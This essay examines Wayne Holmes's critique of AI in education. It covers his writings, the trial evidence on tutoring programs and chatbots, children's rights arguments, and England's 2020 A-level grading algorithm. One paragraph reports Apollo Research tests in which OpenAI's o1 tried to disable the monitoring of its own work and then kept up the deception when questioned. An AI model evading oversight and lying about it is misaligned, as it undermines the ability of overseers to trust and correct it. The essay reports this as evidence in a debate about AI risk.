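# Wayne Holmes's human-rights critique of AI in education

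## Wayne Holmes and his account of AI in education

Wayne Holmes is Professor of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education at University College London (UCL). He studies what happens when schools and universities bring artificial intelligence (AI) into teaching. He and various co-authors argue that companies sell AI tools to schools on thin evidence, that most of these tools use dated teaching methods, and that the children who have to use them get too little protection. He also advises UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Both are trying to write rules for the field.

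Holmes wrote most of the texts with others, and a reader often cannot tell who contributed which idea. He tends to be blunter in his solo work, which consists of one long report and a few talks and interviews.

### Career and writings

Holmes comes from the research community he now criticises. The Org's *Wayne Holmes* lists degrees in film and philosophy and a doctorate in education from Oxford. He worked as a principal researcher at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and as a lecturer at the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university. An older profile, also titled *Wayne Holmes*, says he led the Open University's work on the uses and ethics of AI in education. He has held a post at UCL since December 2020. He was an associate professor there until at least October 2023, and the British Educational Research Association's profile, *Wayne Holmes, Dr*, now lists him as a full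 professor.

Holmes holds a UNESCO chair in the ethics of AI and education with Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National University. The chair marked its first year in May 2026, according to *Celebration of the 1st Anniversary of the UNESCO Chair on Ethics* (2026) from IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia under UNESCO's auspices. Holmes is also the Council of Europe's lead expert on AI and education, and BERA describes him as head of the expert group that is preparing a legal instrument for AI in schools. A larger committee of experts, EDU-IA, now oversees that work. The Riga Graduate School of Law reports that the principal drafter is the lawyer Mark Leiser, so it is unclear how involved Holmes still is in the drafting.

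Holmes's main texts begin with *Intelligence Unleashed* (2016), written with Rose Luckin. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Education: Promises and Implications for Teaching and Learning* (2019) with Maya Bialik and Charles Fadel. With Fengchun Miao, he wrote UNESCO's guidance for policy-makers (2021) and its guidance on generative AI (2023). He wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2022) for the Council of Europe with Jen Persson, Irene-Angelica Chounta, Barbara Wasson and Vania Dimitrova. He alone wrote *The Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2023) for Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions. A preparatory study for the legal instrument, written with Beth Havinga and Persson, followed in 2024. *Critical studies of artificial intelligence and education* (2025), by Holmes, Mouta and colleagues, has 63 authors and builds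 on a survey of 185 people in 56 countries.

The titles alone show the change of tone. The 2016 text was subtitled "an argument for AI in education". By 2022 the subtitle included the words "a critical view", and in May 2026 the holders of the UNESCO chair launched a forthcoming *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education* (VideoLectures, *UNESCO Chair celebration and launch*, 2026).

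### AIED, AI&ED and the four-part map

AIED, short for AI in education, is an academic field dating from the 1980s whose members build and study software that supports learning. It has had its own journal since 1989 and its own international society since 1993. Holmes and colleagues trace its ambitions to the "teaching machines" of the 1930s, whose inventors already promised personalised lessons and less work for teachers. The similar abbreviation AI&ED, short for AI and education, is Holmes's umbrella term for teaching with AI, teaching about AI and preparing people to live with it. He still uses it, for instance in *A Multidisciplinary Research Agenda for Artificial Intelligence, Education, Learning, and Instruction* (Jaldemark, Lundin and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored.

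Holmes and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, over roughly the previous decade, AIED tools had "escaped" from the laboratory and become the products of heavily funded companies. It would be unfair to treat every complaint about those products as a complaint about the research. One of the five authors, Dimitrova, was president of the AIED society when the report came out. Holmes himself does not always separate the products from the research. In his 2023 report, AIED means any use of AI in teaching, commercial or academic.

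The 2019 book sorted the whole area under four headings, which the Council of Europe report took over.

*Learning with AI* is the use of AI-driven tools in teaching, and in running the places where teaching happens.

*Using AI to learn about learning* means analysing the data that pupils generate in software (answers, clicks, mouse movements) to find out how they learn or which of them may drop out. Researchers call this learning analytics. The head of the tutoring company Knewton claimed in 2012 that it collected five to ten million usable data points per student per day. Holmes and colleagues include learning analytics because it draws on similar data and techniques to AI, although they do not count it as AI in the strict sense because AI almost always automates something.

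*Learning about AI* covers AI techniques and the statistics and coding behind them. Elements of AI, a free course from Finland, is an example.

*Preparing for AI* concerns how the technology may affect people's jobs, privacy and treatment by institutions. For example, a literature teacher might show a class a machine-written poem and ask what it means to be human if a machine can write poetry.

Holmes and colleagues consider preparing for AI part of learning about AI, but give it a separate heading so that schools do not treat it as a formality. They also call the two the human and technological dimensions of "AI literacy", an idea central to Holmes's policy work. Later, in 2023, Holmes used only two categories, teaching with AI and teaching about it, and placed software that predicts dropouts among the tools for institutions.

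### Tools for learners, teachers and institutions

Learning with AI divides further by whom the tool supports. The typical product for learners is the intelligent tutoring system, software that estimates what a pupil knows and picks the next exercise, hint or explanation to match. One example is ASSISTments, a free homework program developed at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. The pupil gets some information, then an activity and perhaps a quiz. Depending on the answers, the system gives another explanation or lets the pupil skip ahead. Holmes explains that these systems usually contain models of the subject, of effective teaching and of the individual learner. Most of the research and money in the field have gone into this kind of software.

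Tools that help teachers without taking over part of their job are much rarer. One example is X5GON, which scans the internet for good teaching materials in response to a teacher's query. Holmes does not count the dashboards that companies attach to their tutoring software and advertise as help for teachers.

GRADE is an example of AI for institutions. The University of Texas at Austin used it to recommend whether to admit an applicant, based on test scores, academic record and texts such as letters of recommendation. By 2020 the university had dropped it because of its biases.

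The 2023 report lists thirteen types of tool for students, seven for teachers and five for institutions, and names more than 150 products. The list is long because, Holmes argues, people can judge the efficacy or safety only of a particular type or product, not of AI in education as a whole. This rule applies to critics as well as salespeople, and it is in tension with some of the joint texts, which contain sweeping judgements about "almost every existing commercial AI tool".

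### What Holmes and his co-authors take AI to be

There is no agreed definition of AI. Holmes and colleagues prefer the one from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which describes machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. They like its breadth, because it covers both older rule-based programs, whose makers write out the steps of reasoning, and machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from large amounts of data. It also leaves room for future techniques. They also like its cautious wording that AI systems often "appear to operate autonomously", which doesn't claim that they actually do.

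They object to the word "learning" in the definition, suggesting that learning may require a consciousness or agency that machines entirely lack, "now and for the foreseeable future". They have the same complaint about "recognition" and about "intelligence" itself, since the researchers who chose the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s took for granted that people can create a non-human intelligence. A year later Holmes wrote, less tentatively, that no AI system is intelligent in any meaningful sense. He suggested that a more accurate name would be "Automatic Statistical-, Probability- or Rule-based Analysis, Prediction, Control or Generation Systems", though he conceded that the acronym would never catch on.

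Holmes and colleagues describe AI as "a complex sociotechnical artefact" rather than a thinking machine, meaning that people and institutions make it through social processes as well as code. Their clearest example is the hidden labour of badly paid workers in developing economies, who clean data, label images and moderate content. The idea can be extended to schools. A head teacher who buys a tutoring program also adopts a company's decisions about what counts as progress, and can ask who made them and why.

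This point about people and institutions is stronger than the point about words. Computer scientists use "learning" to mean only that a program gets better at a task as it processes data. The 2022 report's own glossary defines machine learning in much this way, as software that finds patterns and adapts "without specific step-by-step instructions", which does not require a conscious learner. Denying that AI has agency also settles less than it may seem to, because a program with no wishes of its own can still pursue an objective by steps that its makers neither intended nor foresaw, and somebody then has to deal with the results.

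### Limits of the technology, seen from 2022 and from 2026

The Council of Europe report came out in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its remarks on what AI can do predate that release. Holmes and colleagues wrote that language models such as GPT-3 are impressive but "often write nonsense". Citing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, they reported the view of "some researchers" that machine learning would soon reach its limits and that significant further progress would need a new approach, perhaps combining it with older rule-based AI. They also wrote that superhuman machines that humanity cannot control "remain mythical".

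Four years later, "nonsense" no longer describes the best models, though they still give false answers in fluent prose. Holmes pointed out in 2023 that an expert immediately notices what ChatGPT leaves out or makes up, while someone new to the topic probably does not. Pupils are nearly always new to the topic, so the practical worry remains.

The predicted ceiling, which Holmes and his co-authors reported as other people's opinion, has not appeared. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had earned a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. Those models worked in ordinary language. Someone who shares Marcus's view might point instead to DeepMind's silver-medal score of the year before, when its systems wrote proofs in a formal language for a rule-based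 program to check, which looks much like the combination he asked for.

The word "mythical" is their own, and they hardly argue for it. In that passage they cite Ray Kurzweil's book on the Singularity (a predicted runaway growth of machine intelligence) and a Wikipedia article on Skynet (the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films), but no research on AI safety.

In October 2023, Holmes argued that there was "little prospect" of genuinely intelligent AI, often called artificial general intelligence, in the foreseeable future. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who expected AI to become much more intelligent than people and asked, "How do we survive that?" Holmes replies that generative AI strings words together in ways common in its source data and understands neither the data nor its output. He also makes the political argument that those who call AI intelligent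 often stand to gain from selling or deploying it, and that the claim draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Similarly, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru said that she worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over.

The political argument explains why a company might exaggerate, but it does not explain Hinton's warnings well, since he left Google that same year to speak freely about the dangers. Even if Holmes's argument about understanding is right, it does not answer Hinton's question, because how hard a system is to control depends on what it can do. Systems that, on Holmes's account, understand nothing have already matched gold medallists at the Mathematical Olympiad.

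Small failures of control have already appeared in tests. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a firm that examines AI models for deceptive behaviour, published experiments with several models, including OpenAI's o1. The researchers gave o1 a goal and let it discover a way to switch off the monitoring of its own work. It tried to do so in a small share of runs, and when the researchers questioned it about its actions in such tests, it mostly kept up the deception. These situations were staged and are far from a superhuman machine that nobody can stop, but they are enough to make "mythical" a poor description of the concern.

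This affects the critique of AI in schools less than one might think. Whether a maths program teaches well, or whether a school may give a child's data to a company, does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence. But an argument that AI is too weak to do something, such as mark an essay, needs to be checked again with each new model, unlike an argument about who owns the system and who is responsible for it.

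It is hard to say whether Holmes has changed his mind, because a limited search found no statement by him on general AI or catastrophic risk after October 2023. In *The False Promise of AI in Classrooms*, a talk from about 2025, he calls the quality of language models' output "very, very weak" and then discusses their effects on learning, human rights and the climate. His most recent interview, summarized in the European Commission's *Generative AI in education needs media literacy and critical thinking* (2026), is about misplaced trust. He says that earlier classroom technology, from calculators to interactive whiteboards, was clearly a tool, whereas generative AI feels conversational and confident, and that new users in particular believe it too readily. He recommends that schools slow down and get help deciding when not to use it.

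## The argument that AI tools teach poorly and are poorly tested

Holmes advises slowing down because, he argues, most of the software teaches badly and hardly anyone has properly checked whether it works. His criticism of the teaching is mainly about intelligent tutoring systems.

### A pupil and a tutoring program

Suppose an eleven-year-old girl starts a unit on adding fractions with an AI teaching program. The program has a model of teaching, which includes rules such as keeping exercises neither too easy nor too hard, and a model of the learner, which it uses to apply those rules to her. According to Holmes, Bialik and Fadel (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education*, the learner model can include her answers, her misconceptions, the material she struggled with and sometimes her emotional state. Most systems also use data from all their previous users to predict what will suit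 her.

She begins with a short test, which the program uses to estimate how likely she is to have each skill, such as finding a common denominator. Many systems then update the estimate after every exercise with a method called knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. Suppose the estimate for common denominators starts at 40%. The program assumes that a pupil who has the skill still answers wrongly 10% of the time, that a pupil who lacks it guesses right 20% of the time, and that each exercise gives a pupil who lacks it a 10% chance of learning it. If she gets the first exercise right, the probability that she already had the skill is 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 75%. The chance that she learned it from the exercise raises the estimate to about 78%. A wrong answer would have lowered it to about 17%.

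If she makes the common mistake of adding the denominators, the program detects it and gives her a hint, perhaps a picture of a half and a third of the same cake. Then it picks another exercise of suitable difficulty. Three right answers in a row from the start would take the estimate to about 99%. Such programs often count a skill as mastered at 95%, so she would move on to the next skill.

This is much more responsive than the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1958 teaching machine, which gave every pupil the same questions in the same order.

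### Personal paths to a fixed destination

An AI tool may give one pupil three exercises and another thirty, but both end up adding the same fractions. Holmes and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is a weak kind of personalisation, because it adapts only the route to a fixed outcome. Real personalisation, they argued, would help each pupil to fulfil their own potential and gain more control over their learning. They knew of no commercial tool that did this.

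They call the method "spoon-feeding" because the program presents preselected content in portions small enough that pupils rarely fail, which favours remembering over thinking. They contrast it with approaches such as productive failure, in which pupils try to solve a problem before anyone shows them the method. Most pupils get it wrong, but the attempt prepares them to understand the explanation that follows, and a program that offers a hint after the first mistake cuts that attempt short.

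The complaint that these programs take every pupil to the same destination is partly a complaint about schools. A human teacher with a set curriculum does the same, and a half plus a third has the same answer for every pupil. The complaint is stronger if a school gives the programs a large part of the week, because that leaves less time for projects and discussion. Holmes and colleagues found no commercial tool that supported pupils working together, although researchers had built some.

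"Spoon-feeding" is also less clearly wrong than they suggest. Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006) that beginners learn more from full explanations and worked examples than from finding things out for themselves. Educational researchers still disagree about this, so it is unfair to say that a program that explains and drills ignores sixty years of research.

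Chatbots have since made it possible for a pupil to ask about anything, in any order, instead of working towards a fixed destination. But she can also ask for the answer to her homework, and the chatbot will usually give it unless somebody has set it up to refuse.

### Exams and the proposals of 2019

Holmes and colleagues' other main example of automating a poor practice is e-proctoring, software that watches people through their webcams during an exam and flags signs of cheating. The business grew enormously when exams moved online during the pandemic. Critics accused the products of intrusion, racial discrimination and worsening mental health problems, and some students could not take their exams because the software failed. The software seems to have had little effect on cheating. Holmes and colleagues object more broadly that the developers put this effort into preserving the exam when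 they could have looked for a better way to assess people.

The 2019 book's boldest suggestion is to replace exams with continuous assessment, in which software follows a pupil's ordinary work and builds up a record of what she can do. Nesta, the foundation where Holmes once worked, made a similar forecast in 2019, that AI would lead to "a serious rethinking of the necessity of exams", but exams are still in use. The book also proposes a learning companion, which would stay with a learner for years and help her decide what to study and how, and an AI teaching assistant, which would take on some of a teacher's chores and leave the teacher in charge.

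Continuous assessment needs the kind of data collection that Holmes and colleagues condemned three years later. An exam samples a few hours of a pupil's year, but software that replaces it has to record her work all the time, including when she is tired or trying something out. In the 2022 report they reject the comparison between this monitoring and a teacher keeping an eye on the class, because a teacher's attention is personal and brief, whereas a company stores the data, compares hundreds of thousands of children and profits from the results. They also agree that children should have a "free unmonitored space of development".

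A school could resolve part of this conflict by keeping the record on its own computers, barring the company from using it and deleting it when the pupil leaves. That would deal with the objection about companies, but the pupil would still have no unmonitored space. A learning companion has the same problem, since it is useful only if it keeps a record of the pupil. A teaching assistant can work with much less data. Holmes and colleagues mention a tool that offers prompts and shortcuts while the teacher does the grading, and it needs little beyond the work pupils already hand in.

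### Teachers' work

In his report for Education International, Holmes warns that AI reduces teachers to operators of technology, while companies decide what pupils learn and how. He also doubts that AI saves time, arguing that many applications only displace teachers' time because teachers struggle to make the system work for their own class. The education researcher Ben Williamson cites the report in his keynote notes *Critical Keywords of AI in Education* (2024) to support a similar point, that schools end up with extra work when outsiders introduce AI without thinking through the consequences.

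Holmes and colleagues point out that marking, though it looks like drudgery, teaches teachers a lot about their pupils, and that no dashboard can replace reading pupils' work. They also argued that AI could not mark with a teacher's depth or accuracy, and noted that Australia had dropped a plan for automated marking of state-wide exams in 2018. The claim about accuracy needs checking against current models, but the point about what teachers learn holds however well AI marks.

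There is now some evidence against Holmes on whether AI saves teachers time. In December 2024 the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, published a trial with 259 science teachers. Those who used ChatGPT with a guide spent about 56 minutes a week preparing the lessons studied, compared with 82 minutes for the others, and a panel of experts saw no noticeable difference in the quality of the materials. But teachers controlled this tool and could ignore it, so we can learn little from the trial about a tutoring program that a school makes them use.

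AI can also help teachers. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Rose Wang and colleagues described a US trial with 900 human tutors and 1,800 pupils, in which some tutors could ask an AI system for suggestions while they taught online. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. Holmes has long complained that developers neglect tools of this kind.

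### What is wrong with the evidence

Holmes and colleagues accept that researchers have been evaluating AI tools for decades, but they object that most of the studies were small, short and limited to narrow scientific questions, and that few of the evaluators were independent. The independent evaluators usually compared the tool with "business as usual", meaning lessons without any such software. If the pupils with the tool do better, the reason may be the AI or just the use of a computer. The evaluators also looked only at academic progress, and not at how the tool affected pupils' thinking, their mental health or the teacher's role.

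The research on Course Signals, a Purdue University system that warned students at risk of failing, shows how easily a weak study design can mislead. The system's developers reported that students who took two or more courses with it were much more likely to stay at the university. Critics then pointed out that students who stayed longer had more time to take such courses. A randomised trial, in which researchers decide by lot who gets the tool, avoids this mistake.

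The objection to "business as usual" comparisons is right if one wants to know whether the AI itself makes the difference. But a head teacher with a limited budget may simply want to know whether pupils will learn more with the product than they do now, and for that the comparison is sensible.

### Two sigma and the older trials

Much of the optimism about AI tutors goes back to a 1984 article by the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He reported that pupils with a personal tutor did two standard deviations, or "two sigma", better than pupils in an ordinary class. A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread, and an effect size is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 2.0 lifts the median pupil above about 98% of pupils taught in the usual way, while an effect of 0.3 lifts her above only about 62%.

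Bloom's tutors were people, and the experiments lasted about three weeks. Williamson notes that nobody has fully replicated the result, although technology leaders such as Bill Gates and Sam Altman cite it in support of AI in schools. Kurt VanLehn, who reviewed the research on tutoring in 2011, put the effect of human tutors at 0.79 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 79th percentile. He thought Bloom's figure was so high partly because the tutored pupils had to score 90% before moving on, while a comparison class needed only 80%. Holmes and colleagues gave VanLehn's figure in a footnote in 2019, but the 2022 report repeats Bloom's claim without it.

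VanLehn also found that tutoring programs which respond to each step of a pupil's work had an effect of 0.76, almost as large as human tutors had. In 2014 Wenting Ma and colleagues combined many studies and found an effect of 0.42 compared with a teacher in front of a class. Compared with other teaching software, which lacked a model of the pupil, the effect was 0.57. This partly addresses the worry about "business as usual", because all the pupils in that comparison used computers.

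Other reviews support Holmes and his co-authors, and suggest that short studies and tailor-made tests make the software look more effective than it is. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher found in 2016 that the average effect was 0.73 when evaluators used tests written to fit the program, but only 0.13 on standardised tests, which is enough to move the median pupil to about the 55th percentile. In school mathematics, Saiying Steenbergen-Hu and Harris Cooper found effects between 0.01 and 0.09 in 2013. The effects were smaller in programs that lasted a school year or more than in shorter ones.

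Holmes and colleagues name three exceptions to the lack of robust independent evidence. One of them, the geometry program Cognitive Tutor, is an odd choice, because pupils who used it did worse than the others, by 0.19 standard deviations, in the 2010 study they cite. That study, by John Pane and colleagues, was a robust randomised trial over three years in eight American high schools. Many of the teachers had trouble with the style of teaching the program called for. In a much larger 2014 trial of the algebra version, in 147 schools, Pane and colleagues found no effect in the first year and an effect of about 0.20 among high school pupils in the second. The homework program ASSISTments, another of the exceptions, had an effect of 0.18 in 43 schools in Maine. Effects of this size are useful, but they are about a tenth of what Bloom's article led people to hope for.

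### Trials of generative AI tutors

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues report the most impressive result for a chatbot, from a trial with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In one week, half the students studied a topic at home with a tutor built on GPT-4, while the others attended a class where they solved problems together with help from the instructors. The next week the groups swapped. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the AI tutor, and students typically took less time. Kestin and colleagues put the effect between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations, which would move a median student to between the 77th and 90th percentile.

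The result is hard to dismiss because the trial compared the tutor with good teaching. The tutor's designers told it to take one step at a time and not to give away the solution, and they supplied worked answers to prevent mistakes. But the trial covered two lessons, the students took the test straight afterwards, and the people who built the tutor also ran the study. Harvard students are also unusually good at studying alone.

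In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to three groups for four maths sessions. One group practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that withheld answers and gave hints teachers had helped to write, and the third with only books and notes. During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and those with the hints scored 127% higher. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hints did about as well as the group without AI.

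Many of the pupils with the plain chatbot had asked for the answers and did not realise that they had learned less. The chatbot was right only about half the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that may not help, because reliable answers are even more tempting to copy. The hints prevented the harm, but the large gain those pupils made in practice had also disappeared by the exam.

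In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in which pupils practised English with a chatbot while a teacher guided the sessions. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in English, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the additional hours with a teacher. Holmes and colleagues complain about this weakness. They concede that the case for AI is stronger where qualified teachers are scarce, but add that it addresses the effects of the shortage without reducing it.

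In a British trial in 2025, Google and the education company Eedi gave 165 pupils in five secondary schools online help with maths from either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. Human tutors checked every LearnLM message before it was sent and approved about three quarters with little or no change. Pupils who had help from LearnLM solved the first problem on the next topic 66% of the time, against 61% for those with a human tutor alone. The trial was small, and the companies that made the products ran it.

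All these trials used models well behind today's, and none followed pupils for more than a few months. Holmes's current view fits their results fairly well. In his May 2026 interview with the European Commission, he argued that there is not yet enough evidence to call many classroom uses of generative AI effective, and he was most wary of uses that make pupils over-reliant on it in core learning tasks. The Turkish results support that worry, but they also show that a lot depends on the design, so "many uses" is more accurate than "all uses".

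He also argues that effectiveness depends on what education is for. He borrows three purposes from the philosopher Gert Biesta: gaining knowledge and credentials, learning to live with others, and becoming oneself. The trials measure knowledge almost exclusively. A chatbot could raise physics scores and still leave a student less willing to work through a hard problem alone, and nobody has measured that effect over several years. But if critics answer every good test result by saying that education is about more than tests, no evidence could ever count in a tool's favour, so they should say in advance which results would change their minds.

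### Staged trials, as in medicine

In the 2022 report, Holmes and colleagues propose testing AI tools before they reach classrooms, in stages similar to those of drug trials. A new drug goes first to a few dozen people to see whether it is safe, then to a few hundred to see whether it seems to work, and then into a large randomised trial against the existing treatment. Doctors continue to report side effects after it goes on sale. Holmes and colleagues want developers to show that their AI tools are effective and safe, because the tools have unknown effects on children's developing minds and schools use them on a large scale. They complain that governments now often discover a failure only after signing a long contract.

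The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot at any time. The model that Bastani and colleagues tested in 2023 was out of date by the time the journal version of their study appeared in 2025. A teaching tool's results also depend heavily on the teacher, as the geometry trial showed. Schools have never required this kind of proof for textbooks, so it would be odd to demand it for a program that drills spelling.

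A lighter version of the medical standard would still be worth having, with short trials for low-risk tools, longer ones for tools that take over a large part of teaching, and new trials when the model changes substantially. The Council of Europe is planning a framework for evaluating educational technology, which could set such rules. The medical requirement that developers consider foreseeable misuse carries over particularly well to education. With a homework chatbot, the most foreseeable misuse is that pupils will ask it for the answers. Bastani and colleagues tested the effect of this with only four practice sessions and an exam without the chatbot.

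## The argument from children's rights and democracy

A tool that teaches well can still collect more information about a child than anyone needs, or make decisions about her that nobody can explain. Holmes and colleagues devote much of the 2022 report to this problem. They found little writing on AI, education and human rights, so they started from a general list of rights and worked out what each would mean in a school. The list came from a primer that David Leslie and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute had written for the Council of Europe. Some of the rights are already law, and others are proposals.

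### From a right to a limit

The argument from dignity begins with Leslie's principle that people should keep any task that would risk violating human dignity if a machine did it. Holmes and colleagues conclude that human teachers should do all teaching and assessment, unless somebody can show that using AI does not risk violating children's dignity. They assume, without defending it, that teaching and marking are such tasks until proven otherwise. That is plausible for a judgement that decides whether a pupil goes to university, but hard to believe of a spelling quiz. A teacher who reads out the lowest marks to the class can hurt a child's dignity more than a program that marks the quiz silently. The burden of proof is also nearly impossible to meet, because nobody can show that a practice carries no risk.

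Holmes and colleagues' argument from autonomy is more precise. People have a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them, and a right to challenge such decisions and have a person review them. Grades and university places clearly have significant effects, so software alone should not decide them. Holmes and colleagues extend this to the path a program chooses for each pupil. Choosing one fractions exercise is hardly a significant decision, but misjudging a girl at the start and keeping her on easy work for two years is, and it might go unnoticed. It would help a lot if her teacher could see the reasons for the program's choices and overrule them. Holmes and colleagues found no easily available commercial tool with good enough explanations for that.

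The argument from privacy rests on the observation that people behave differently when they think somebody is watching them. Many British and American schools use software that scans everything children type and flags signs of self-harm or extremism. A pupil who knows this may not dare to look up a question about sex or drugs. However, in *The use of AI in education*, Michael Reiss (2021), a science educator at UCL, mentions a tool that English schools use to predict self-harm and eating disorders, and reports claims that it has already reduced self-harm. If those claims are true, some loss of privacy may be worth it.

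Holmes and colleagues see a difference in kind between a teacher who notices a child's frown and a company whose program detects the same frown and stores the data. Hackers can steal that data, and removing a child's name often no longer prevents others from identifying her. But most of the difference comes from storage and ownership, and schools kept files on pupils long before AI. The argument succeeds against the products they describe, but it does not rule out a program that keeps no data.

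### Consent and compulsory schooling

Schools often ask parents to sign a form consenting to their child's use of an AI tool. Holmes and colleagues argue that the signature has no legal value if the school requires the tool, because consent is valid only if people give it freely and can refuse without suffering for it. Children have to go to school, and the school controls their lessons and marks. Parents who object to a maths program may fear that their child will sit alone with a worksheet while the others are taught. It is also unclear what withdrawing consent would achieve after a company has used the child's data to train a model.

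The school may still be allowed to use the program. European data protection law also lets public bodies process personal data without consent when they need it for a task in the public interest, such as teaching. The school then has to justify the processing rather than rely on signed consent. In a project on an adaptive learning program, Norway's data protection authority examined whether pupils' legal right to teaching adapted to their needs could justify processing their data.

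The argument about economic exploitation starts from the same compulsion. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from such exploitation. Companies use the data pupils produce in their schoolwork to improve products they sell, and the pupils cannot decline or share in the profit. Holmes and colleagues conclude that going to school must not make a child an unwilling research subject or product tester. They believe that data protection law already forbids nearly all such commercial use, but that the authorities do not enforce it enough.

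The conclusion seems right, since no child needs to improve a company's product in order to learn, although doing fractions on a screen is very different from child labour. Holmes and colleagues are less clear about who owns the data. They note that treating personal data as property is an American idea that fits poorly with European human rights, yet they also want learners to keep intellectual property rights. A ban on using pupils' data for product development would avoid the question of ownership.

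### The 2020 A-level algorithm

The best-known case in the 2022 report is the grading of A levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, in 2020. The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools to propose a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. Teachers tend to be generous with grades, so exam boards used a statistical model to decide how many of each grade a school would get.

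The method is set out in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), with the example of a school that had 35 pupils in a subject. Over the previous three years, 6.7% of its pupils had earned an A*, the top grade. The model then compared the GCSE results (exams taken at 16) of the new pupils with those of the earlier ones. Judging by national patterns, 6.5% of the new group should get an A*, against 5.2% of the earlier group, so the new group looked slightly stronger. The boards had GCSE results for only 89% of the new pupils, so they counted only 89% of the difference:

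6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%

7.9% of 35 pupils is 2.8, so the top three in the teachers' ranking got an A*. The grades the teachers had proposed made no difference. Finally, the boards adjusted the grade boundaries for the whole country.

Suppose a brilliant pupil goes to a school where nobody has earned an A* in three years. She is first in a class of 25, and her GCSE results put her in the top tenth of A-level candidates. In the subject Ofqual used as its example, 36% of such pupils got an A*. If her classmates are much like the school's earlier pupils, her results raise its expected number of A*s from zero to about a third of one, which rounds to zero. However good her work was, she gets an A at best unless the national adjustment lifts her.

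The model could also create failures. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) describes a school where nobody had recently failed the subject, but the model predicted that 2.3% of 27 pupils would fail. That is 0.6 of a pupil, which rounds to one.

Ofqual knew before results day that the model might give unusual pupils the wrong grades. Its report *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, published in December 2020, describes how analysts searched for very able pupils at schools with average intakes. They flagged 0.3% to 0.4% of entries but could not tell which of these pupils would have done better in an exam, so the pupils had to appeal. *A-Levels 2020* (2020), published by the higher education think tank HEPI three days before results day, called for much broader grounds of appeal, so that any pupil with convincing evidence could challenge an unfair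 grade.

The model lowered about 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, according to Schools Week's *Exams 2020* (2020). After a public outcry, pupils got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Foxglove, a digital rights group, had threatened to sue, arguing that the model graded schools instead of pupils and made automated decisions unlawfully, but the government gave way before a court could rule.

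Holmes and colleagues write that the method favoured pupils at successful schools, typically in richer areas. The evidence on social class is less clear. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports similar adjustments across social groups. Better-off pupils lost more of the top grades, and poorer pupils lost more of the lower ones. But Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) reports that the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, against 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools. An important reason was that private schools have more small classes. The model was unreliable for small groups, so classes of about five or fewer kept their teachers' generous grades.

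In Ofqual's tests, the model was about as accurate as ordinary marking, provided that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly. Pupils often miss their predicted grades in a normal year too, but people accept this because the grade comes from the pupil's own work. Ofqual later acknowledged that pupils in 2020 had not had a chance to show what they could do, so even a one-grade difference seemed unfair. This supports the argument from autonomy better than the claim about rich and poor schools does, because pupils would still have lacked that chance under a more accurate model.

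### Three other cases, and how much AI they involved

The International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification used around the world, also replaced its 2020 exams with a calculation, which combined coursework, teachers' predictions and data on each school's past. Norway's data protection authority planned to order corrections. Some students got higher grades, but the authority had to close the case because the awarding organisation's main office was in Britain. Holmes and colleagues write that this calculation, like the A-level one, relied on the school's past results and not on the student's own. This seems to conflict with their own description of the calculation, which includes coursework.

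Sweden's data protection authority fined a school €20,000 for a trial that used face recognition to take attendance. The students had agreed, but the authority ruled that their consent was invalid because the school had so much power over them. The fine appears to have been upheld on appeal.

Poland's data protection authority fined a primary school €5,000 for using children's fingerprints to check whether they had paid for lunch. The parents had consented in writing, but the authority found the fingerprints unnecessary because the canteen could identify children in other ways. In August 2020 a Warsaw administrative court accepted the parents' consent and annulled the decision. Holmes and colleagues do not mention the ruling, although it came two years before their report and counts against the view that consent in schools is never valid. Much of their argument still holds, because it is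 easier to refuse a fingerprint reader in a canteen than a program used in every maths lesson.

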